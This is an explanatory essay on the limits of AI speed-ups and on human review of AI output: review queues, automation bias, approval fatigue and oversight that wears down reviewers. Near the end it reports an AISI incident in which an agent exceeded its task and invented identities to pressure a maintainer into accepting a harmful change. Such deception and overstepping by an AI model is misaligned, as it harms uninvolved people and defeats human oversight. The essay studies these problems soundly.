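Slow fingers don't seem to be the main limit, because people are also slow at memorising. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, players memorise a scrambled cube before solving it, and one record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 random binary digits in five minutes managed 4.9 bits per second. Some everyday activities are faster, such as reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, so 10 bits per second is a rough typical value and not a strict limit.

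The senses take in far more. Zheng and Meister calculate that the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. This is much higher than the 10 million bits per second in the earlier comparison of children and models, mainly because the retina compresses the signal before sending it to the brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that people use about one bit in every 100 million that the senses take in.

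Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said including them would give a "vastly higher" rate, although he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. The disagreement is largely about what to count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate includes only differences that affect the outcome of a task, such as which key a person presses but not how hard. It is therefore a reasonable measure for office work but a poor one for tasks like carrying a tray across a crowded room.

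At 10 bits per second, a person who learned day and night for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. If that is right, people learn a great deal from very little. Zheng and Meister consider whether people might absorb much more without noticing. They calculate that when kittens were raised among vertical stripes, their brains needed only about two bits to adapt to their surroundings. But the range of angles in a scene is very simple to learn. We can't infer from the kittens how much a child absorbs while learning to catch a ball, so the 4-gigabyte estimate may be much too low.

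AI models exceed the typist's rate. At about 4 bits per token, a model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 400 bits per second, and a company can run thousands of copies. Zheng and Meister think machines will excel at every task people now do, simply because computing power keeps doubling, but that would follow only if processing speed were what limited machines in every task.

### When the world sets the pace

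A fast thinker still has to wait for slow experiments. If AI speeds up a share p of a project by a factor of s and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose a biologist spends two days planning an experiment and analysing the results, and eight days waiting for cells to grow. An AI system that does the biologist's part a thousand times faster shortens the project from ten days to just over eight. Even an infinitely fast system would make the project only 1.25 times faster. A laboratory with enough space could grow a hundred cultures at once, but this helps less when the choice of the next experiment depends on the result of the last. The same problem arises when a project has to wait for customers to respond to a new price or for a court to rule.

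Speed is also less useful when success is hard to check. A computer can run a million attempts at a program overnight and reward the ones that pass a test. It has no such test for a plan to reorganise a hospital, because the results might take years to appear and other changes may have affected them by then. A developer can have another model score the plans immediately, but faster training then also makes it easier for the model being trained to learn whatever the scoring model mistakenly rewards.

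Some jobs depend on knowledge that isn't in any training set. A new office manager finds out over several months which supplier delivers late and whose approval really matters. A model can't read this in advance if nobody has written it down. Its weights are fixed after release, so it has to rely on notes as it learns. Thousands of copies in other offices could pool what they learn, but little of it would be about this office's suppliers.

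Patel counts software engineering among the jobs that regularly involve unforeseen problems, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI will make their work more productive.

### Robots and the shortage of experience

Faster chips can't easily fix the shortage of data in robotics. People have written trillions of words, but hardly anyone has recorded how hard their fingers press while they fold a shirt. Developers therefore pay people to control robots remotely and record the movements. Each hour of recording takes an hour of both a person's and a robot's time, however fast the computer used for training is.

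A million hours of such demonstrations is about the combined waking time of ten people up to age 18. The largest text collections contain hundreds of thousands of times as many words as one person has encountered by that age. So, relative to human experience, developers have much less robot data than text.

Patel concluded in June 2026 that robots aren't already doing useful work everywhere because of poor data efficiency. People can learn to control a robot remotely in hours, Patel argued, while AI systems still fail at open-ended tasks after millions of hours of demonstrations.

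The comparison with remote control is useful because it separates learning from hardware. If a person can clear a table by controlling a robot remotely, the robot's motors and hands must be good enough for the job. But the person has been handling objects since infancy, so the few hours of practice don't show how quickly someone without that experience would learn. Success under remote control also doesn't show that the robot would be cheap, durable or safe enough to sell. Poor learning may well be the main reason robots can't do the work by themselves, but the industry may also be small for other reasons.

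Speed can help if robots practise in simulation, since a computer can run many simulated robots at once. World models such as Dreamer 4's may also be able to learn mostly from ordinary video. But Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft, which has simple controls and objects that don't slip or bend in the player's hand. Video of someone tying a shoelace doesn't directly show the forces on the lace, so a robot would still need some real practice.

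### What the Riemann hypothesis shows

Mathematics has far fewer of these obstacles. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how much the number of primes up to a given point can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

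The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. Alpöge says he steered the work, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a key suggestion near the end.

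This is strong evidence that a system can make an important discovery without learning as people do. Claude learned from far more text than any mathematician could read, and its weights don't change while people use it. Mathematicians need much less data, but their efficient learning hadn't been enough to prove the hypothesis in 167 years of trying.

The result is weaker evidence about other kinds of work. In mathematics, a model can learn from centuries of published work and try out ideas without waiting for cells to grow or customers to answer. Lean can check whether a step is valid. A library of checked results is also a more reliable memory than a model's own notes, which it gradually spoils by rewriting them. A robot in a kitchen has none of these advantages. Claude also worked with a mathematician, so the proof doesn't show whether it would have chosen the problem or found the right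 setting alone.

People may also want to learn more from a proof than that a statement is true. An unreadable proof can settle a question, but it gives mathematicians less help with later ones. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Other AI proofs have been easier to understand. A month earlier, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) described how human experts had made sense of an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

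### Whether AI can find a better way to learn

AI research may be the most important test, because a better learning method could remove many of the other limits. Patel says the leading companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve the problem of data efficiency. He questions whether systems that learn so inefficiently can do this but doesn't settle the question. He is equally critical of people who dismiss the idea that AI could speed up AI progress and of those who assume that "God pops out the other end".

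The best recent evidence comes from a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

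If the old rate of progress counts as one unit a year, the new rate is two units a year, and AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra unit. Without AI, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 units of progress a year. On this simple reading, AI makes the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The estimate is uncertain. METR's main calculation, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, gives a rate 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The 1.4 figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders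 can't fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Faster progress may have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and links it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But these models first appeared in 2024, within METR's comparison period, so their arrival alone doesn't explain a further acceleration after October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain it either, but thinks factors other than AI were probably important in late 2025. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's earlier Mythos model, notes that Anthropic credited people for that model's jump in ability. AI's share of the work may therefore have grown during 2026.

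None of this shows that the models have become more data-efficient. Patel thinks most recent progress has come from more and better training data. If AI helps researchers produce that data faster, scores on well-specified tasks can rise while the learning method stays the same. The newsletter Understanding AI similarly points out that the tasks in another METR benchmark are self-contained and easy to verify, unlike much of what people do at work. METR's estimate shows that inefficient learners can speed up AI research, but not that they can fix their own inefficiency.

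Even so, AI systems are better suited to searching for a more data-efficient method than to most other research. A program can train small models on the same fixed text, measure their errors and keep the methods that do best, without waiting for a person. It could test thousands of ideas this way.

It is hard to know which results to trust. The apparent benefit of training on cellular automata largely disappeared when researchers adjusted the ordinary model's starting weights. A method that works for a small model also may not help a large one. Testing it at full size can take weeks and a large share of a company's chips, so even very fast AI researchers would have to wait.

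METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. For now, a better learning method is more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI working alone.

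## When AI produces work faster than people can review it

People who use AI at work usually have to check at least some of what it produces, and a team that does this behaves like a queue. Whether the team keeps up depends on the arrival rate (how many items come in per hour), the review time (how long a person spends on each item) and the number of reviewers. Its capacity is the most it can clear in an hour:

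capacity = reviewers × 60 ÷ minutes per review

If items arrive faster than that, a backlog builds up:

backlog growth = (arrival rate − capacity) × hours worked

Three reviewers who each spend 20 minutes on an item can clear 9 items an hour between them. If 6 arrive each hour, the reviewers have time to spare. If an AI tool then doubles output to 12 an hour, the backlog grows by 3 an hour, or 24 in an eight-hour day. After a five-day week, 120 items are waiting, which is more than 13 hours' work for the whole team. To stop the backlog growing, the team has to cut each review to 15 minutes, leave a quarter of the items unread or find a fourth reviewer.

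Waits become long well before work arrives as fast as reviewers can handle it, because items come in bunches and some take longer to review than others. The table shows the average wait before a review starts, calculated with a formula that A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges. The calculation assumes that arrivals and review times vary at random.

| Items arriving per hour | Average wait for three reviewers |
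|---|---|
| 6 | 9 minutes |
| 8 | 48 minutes |
| 8.5 | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 9 or more | Grows without limit |

A team that cuts its reviews to exactly 15 minutes therefore still has no spare time to catch up after a slow morning, because it can review only the 12 items that arrive.

### Twice as many code changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months.

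The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were writing code, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review on average.

| | Before the target | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Lines in the median change | 35 | 61 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
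| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes before the target, there were about 310 in spring 2026. The changes also got longer, so a reviewer who read every line would have had roughly 3.5 times as much to read. At the rates in the table, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, and the number that a person commented on rose from 39 to 65. Together, reviewers commented on more changes than before, but most of the extra changes went to AI reviewers or got a human approval without comment. Someone who approved a change silently may still have read it carefully, and the records can't show how often this happened.

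Human review did not get faster. He and his colleagues compared changes labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end of the process, although they didn't go through more rounds of revision. These times include periods when a change was waiting for attention, so they don't measure how long people spent reading.

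Among changes with written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before volume rose, at least 114 hours at the peak in 2025, and at least about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall delays fell further because more of its changes skipped this kind of review. The company coped with the queue mainly by sending less of its work to people, and late in the study it began to let AI tools approve some changes automatically.

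The number of reverts per developer rose, but more slowly than the number of changes, so the share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but weaker evidence that the missing human reviews were unnecessary, because developers revert a change only if someone notices a fault and decides to undo the whole change. Reverts also miss code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

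Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, show a more mixed pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined changes to AI software from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that had no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it. Among contributors whom the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents came into use, to below 30%. Their rate was already low before then, so AI can't explain all of the difference between them and other contributors.

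*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes that people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Developers with little responsibility for the existing code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Of the 692 merged changes from the half with the least responsibility, 398 received no feedback from another person. A cautious project would review these contributors' changes more closely, since they probably know the code least well.

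Reviewers also use AI. In a survey of 2,590 developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 82% had used AI for review, and most of those used it at least half the time. Many asked it to explain a change or draft comments that they then edited, while between 13% and 23% let it write comments autonomously. Interviews suggest that people adopted these tools because the number of changes was growing. The tools shorten the time changes spend in the review queue, but in some reviews counted as "human", an AI tool did much of the reading.

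### From written code to released software

If people remain the slowest part of a process, faster AI should raise output much more in the early stages than in the last one. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub. They measured coding activity in commits (saved sets of changes). Tools that suggest the next piece of code raised activity by 40%. The total increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with agents that work by themselves.

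The gains shrank at each later stage. MIT Sloan reports that developers started 50% more projects and released 30% more software. LeadDev reports that lines of code rose 741% but releases rose only 20%.

Demirer and colleagues describe people as the weak link in the chain. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. A value of 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all, as with left and right shoes. If both kinds of effort start at 1 and count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives this standard formula:

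output = (½ × AI effort⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling AI effort then raises output by 21%. Even unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26% unless people also do more. This example assumes equal weights, but with an elasticity this low, adding more AI soon stops helping whatever the weights are.

The estimate covers all human effort, which includes deciding what to build, testing it and making the parts work together as well as review. Demand may matter too. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total use did not rise, and faster review wouldn't give people more time to use apps.

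### Security flaws waiting for a fix

A similar queue can form when people use AI models to find security flaws in software and report them to its maintainers. A maintainer has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, fix it without breaking anything else, and release a new version. An AI model can search thousands of programs at once, but each program may depend on a handful of people, many of them volunteers.

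Worthless reports also use up review capacity, because someone has to read them before rejecting them. Scientific American notes that some open-source projects have received more low-quality AI submissions, which take up their core developers' time.

A long queue of reported flaws is more dangerous than a long queue of new features, because the flaws are already in software that people are using, and attackers with similar AI tools may find them too. Maintainers can reduce the danger by fixing the most serious flaws first, but they have to assess the reports to know which those are.

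### Fifty pages in half an hour

Office workers face the same problem with reports and presentations. Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* draws on an industry panel and conversations with organisations in New Zealand. A person with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on a subject they know little about. An expert then spends hours correcting it. Writers used to do about 80% of the work on a document and reviewers 20%, but now reviewers do more than 80%. Some reviewers cope by letting through documents they haven't had time to check properly.

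The percentages can reverse without reviewers working more hours. Suppose a report used to take a writer 40 hours and a reviewer 10. If the writer now needs half an hour and the reviewer still needs 10 hours, the reviewer's share of the work rises from 20% to 95%. Reviewers' workload grows when the writer uses the saved time to produce more reports. At half an hour each, one writer could produce 80 in a 40-hour week, enough to occupy 20 reviewers full time.

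Tate and Yang also heard of experts who burn out and leave, and they warn that less experienced colleagues, who trust AI output more readily, may take over. These departures leave fewer reviewers just as more work arrives. One senior manager described a plan to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. Their article is a comment piece and doesn't say how many people they spoke to, so it is better evidence of how the problem arises than of how common it is.

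### Supervising agents at Anthropic

Anthropic's study of its own employees, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. It concludes that human attention now limits how much the agents can get done.

*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists how long an employee would need to read a week's output from their own agents at 250 words a minute. It would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who did nothing else for 40 hours could read about 9% of it. Nobody needs to read everything, just as managers don't read every email their staff write,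 but someone has to choose which parts to read.

Employees increasingly use agents to help manage other agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the share of their interactive sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, says the rise took six months and that meta-work includes writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output. The 22% is a share of sessions with Claude, not of the working day.

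Anthropic also found that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. The queue model shows how this can happen. If an agent works for 10 minutes between questions and a person needs 2 minutes to answer each one, that person can keep 6 agents busy. With 25 agents, it takes 50 minutes to answer them all once, so each agent works for 10 of every 50 minutes and waits for the other 40, or 80% of the time.

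Neely points out a simpler explanation, which is that agents wait while people are off work. A 40-hour working week leaves 128 of the week's 168 hours free, so an agent whose session stays open all week could be idle 76% of the time even if its user answered instantly during working hours. Hochstein adds that the report doesn't discuss whether the business loses anything important when agents are idle. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how overloaded the staff are. The reading times are more convincing because they don't depend on when people work.

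There was no sign that faster work led to more discarded code, just as at the company that He and colleagues studied. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, says that developers deleted or reverted code written by agents and by people at the same rate. Neither result shows how well anyone understood the code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish a measure of how well people oversee its agents' actions and can intervene in them.

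Few people run many AI agents at once yet. Jellyfish Research found in *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* that 84% of users ran only one or two at a time. Even those who ran several spent about 80% of their time with just one, possibly because it took all their attention.

### When there is no time to ask

A backlog of code changes can wait for a reviewer because the changes do nothing until someone approves them. In automated trading, human approval would come too late. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to a signal, without thinking about what it means. In that time, a program that places an order every 100 microseconds would place 2,500, and the price it was responding to might have changed.

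Nobody can be in the loop for each of these orders, but a person on the loop can watch and stop the program. How much damage the program does first depends on how quickly they manage it:

damage = loss per minute × minutes to notice, understand and stop the fault

On 1 August 2012, the US firm Knight Capital started using new trading software that it had failed to install on one of its eight servers. The old code on that server sent out a stream of unwanted orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the firm made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the losses worse. They could have stopped the system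 at any time, but they spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand what was wrong.

An automatic stop can work much faster. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 futures contracts in 14 seconds, mostly passing them back and forth, as prices fell. The exchange's software then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover. People had decided beforehand what would trigger the halt, so nobody had to decide anything during those seconds. Trading firms also set limits in advance on order size and how much a program can lose. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the Commission's charges, including that it lacked adequate limits.

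Most actions by AI agents don't have to happen immediately. An agent can delete a customer database in a second, but it can usually wait an hour for permission with little harm. A person can therefore approve an action before it happens, unless the delay would defeat its purpose, as in trading or blocking a cyberattack already under way.

When the queue is long, reviewers may not reach an urgent request even within an hour, especially if agents don't indicate which requests are urgent. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compares agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as for help with a bleeding finger. In the example of the three reviewers, an urgent request that joined the queue behind 24 others would wait 2 hours and 40 minutes. The reviewers could deal with it sooner only if they could identify it without reading the other 24 first.

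## Whether a human reviewer catches the errors

A team that keeps up with its queue still has to notice the errors in the work it reads. Engineers met this problem decades ago in factories and cockpits. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automating a plant can make its operators' job harder. The automatic system handles normal running, and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. But operators need practice to stay good at taking over, and the automatic system now does the work that gave them that practice. A practised operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while someone out of practice tends to overshoot and correct repeatedly. Faults also call for unusual actions, so an operator who has lost skill through lack of practice needs more skill than average to handle them.

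Monitoring an automatic system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installs a computer because it decides better than people, its operators may have no good way to judge its decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

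The operators she described had minutes or seconds to act. Someone reviewing a report can put it aside and look things up, so her argument about speed matters less for office work, though her points about practice and attention still apply.

### Deference, fatigue and lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence that it is wrong, and it can affect even skilled, alert reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Long experience gave only partial protection,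 as accuracy among very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Part of the difference may arise because correct suggestions improved accuracy, and few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong three times in ten.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

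A test with dangerous commands is more informative. The website Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can explain that decline, but not why they missed about five in six near the start. Anthropic released the figures while promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval, so it had an interest in the result.

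Loss of skill takes longer to develop, and it also shows when the AI is switched off. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* describes a study of 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The share in which they found a growth that can turn into cancer fell from 28.4% before they got used to working with an AI assistant to 22.4% afterward. Automation bias in the usual sense can't explain the drop, because the doctors had no AI suggestions to accept. But they were also performing more procedures by then, so fatigue may explain it instead.

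### Forty heart sounds

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a direct test of whether doctors notice an AI system getting worse. The researchers asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system, which they said was 96% accurate. In fact, they had edited its recommendations so that nine were right in the first ten trials, six in the second ten, five in the third ten and none in the last ten. In the last ten trials, the picture shown with each sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken.

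The physicians' accuracy after seeing the recommendations fell from 81% in the first ten trials to 58% in the last ten, where guessing would score 50%. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

In the first ten trials, the physicians would have been more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation, since the system was 90% accurate. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, roughly, depending on whether they caught none of its errors or all of them. In the remaining trials, when the system was failing, they did better than the system but worse than physicians working without it.

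Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. Researchers call this cognitive forcing and expected it to keep people thinking for themselves. It didn't improve performance overall. In the last ten trials, this group got 52% right, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the recommendation first. Their initial answers were still about as accurate as at the start, and better than the final answers they replaced them with, but they had become less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system.

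With 24 people in each group, the 13-point difference in the last ten trials has a margin of error of about 14 points. The result is therefore weak evidence that forming a view first does harm, but fairly good evidence that it brought no large benefit here.

The experiment differs from hospital work in several ways. Of the 48 "physicians", 18 were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants had no patient to examine. The system always deteriorated in the same order and within a single session. The last ten trials combined wrong advice with mismatched pictures, so nobody can tell which caused the poor results. The published procedure also includes no step for telling participants the right answer. Hospital doctors would eventually learn of some of their mistakes, but they would be working under more pressure.

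### What the Yale trial tested

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a trial at Yale University and describes no step in which a human reviewed a model's work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks themselves, either alone or with help from one of 13 language models in a chat window. *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* (Fuqua, 2026) makes the trial seem like even stronger evidence against reviewers, because it says that stronger models produced better work until someone added a human reviewer.

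Expert graders marked the results out of 7. On tasks that involved analysis and writing, people working alone averaged 3.52. Models working alone improved by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computation used to train them, and the best scored above 6. People working with a model averaged about 4.35, whichever model they used. Human help therefore improved the work of weak models but made the work of the strongest models much worse.

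Merali concludes that people actively degraded the best models' output. The averages fit that explanation, but they don't show what each participant edited. Participants may have asked for help with only part of a task, or asked badly, and never received the answer the model gave when working alone. A grade of 5 or more doubled their pay from $15 to $30, so they had good reason to hand in strong work. They finished faster with newer models, by about 8% for each year of progress, so some of the improvement went into saving time.

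The trial is good evidence that a person in charge of a strong model can waste much of its ability, at least on tasks that take about half an hour. It provides little evidence about someone who has to approve or reject a finished answer. The first ten heart sounds are closer to that situation, and people did worse than the system alone there too.

### How agents may wear down their supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an agent has to supervise it while finishing a task of their own. The agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than anyone can follow, so people take shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, may treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct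 because it passes its tests. Each shortcut saves effort but also removes an occasion for careful thought, which makes the next shortcut more tempting.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers can treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents. If tired people tend to approve short, confident summaries, training will favour such summaries, and the next version's mistakes will be easier to miss. This is a prediction from known effects, and nobody has yet studied an agent and its users through the full cycle.

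Their remedies fall into six groups. The table gives an example of each.

| Group | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | Reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's | Automation bias |
| Choice of decisions | The agent presents a finished unit of work in one batch | Approval fatigue |
| Monitoring the reviewer | Someone plants known errors to see whether the reviewer finds them | Unnoticed loss of attention |
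| Training | Reviewers regularly do the task without AI | Loss of skill |
| Scheduling | Reviewers take compulsory breaks and rotate between tasks | Fatigue |
| Job design | The reviewer gains nothing from approving the work | Pressure to approve |

The method given as an example of friction is the one that failed to help the physicians. Mitchell and colleagues don't expect any one remedy to be enough and recommend combining several, but the result shows that even a sensible idea about attention needs testing before anyone relies on it. Planted errors may make operators stop trusting a system because it seems to fail more often, a risk that Bainbridge pointed out. Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

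Figures from Claude Code offer some support for reviewing larger units of work. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only about 3% of its individual requests. Users may read plans more carefully, but plans may also contain more worth rejecting.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for someone to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. That explains why overseeing an agent is harder to learn, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, many of them about older kinds of automation, so the evidence that agents in particular cause long-term harm is still thin.

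### A maintainer who refused

People do sometimes stop serious harm. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running cybersecurity exercises with agents that had internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that went beyond its task and proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project. The agent invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, but the maintainer refused the change.

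This was a harder test than most reviewers face, because the agent was trying to deceive the person checking its work. But the maintainer had some advantages over someone supervising their own agent. They hadn't asked for the change and had no work that depended on it, so refusing took little effort. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this separation of roles.

We can't judge from one success how often reviewers would catch such a change, since cases where they missed one would be harder to find. AISI says that in several cases the margin was "narrow, resting on human vigilance". Its staff discovered the problem another way, when automatic security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and they shut the exercises down within an hour.

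### Where people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people, AI systems and the two combined. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Two tasks from one research group show how much the result can vary, even with equally accurate AI systems.

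| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Across the experiments, combining people with AI tended to beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Combinations also did better at creating content than at choosing between fixed options, though the gain for creative tasks was small enough that it could be due to chance.

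Models have improved a lot since 2023, so more tasks probably now resemble the hotel reviews. But people can still improve on a system that matches them if they have information it lacks. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 people in a classroom played a game of ordering stock for a shop. A language model that used a standard ordering formula scored 0.482 by itself (higher scores mean more profit). People who used only the formula scored 0.466. People who saw the model's recommendation and its reasons, then made the final decision, scored 0.534.

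People helped most when the model misread the situation, for example by failing to detect that an order had been lost. But when the model placed the orders and people could only give it general guidance every four rounds, the score was 0.464, no better than the model alone.

The shop game had features that many review jobs lack. Players made the same kind of decision repeatedly, could use information about the product and season, and later saw how much stock they had sold. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalysed the studies behind the earlier pooled results and found that human–AI combinations tended to do better when participants learned how their decisions turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when people also got this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. These findings are tentative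 because the studies also differed in other ways.

A mathematical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a reason why shared knowledge reduces the benefit of combining people and AI. In the model, a person and an AI together can outperform either one alone only if the AI becomes good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the person. The more their knowledge overlaps, the smaller the gap between those two levels of ability.

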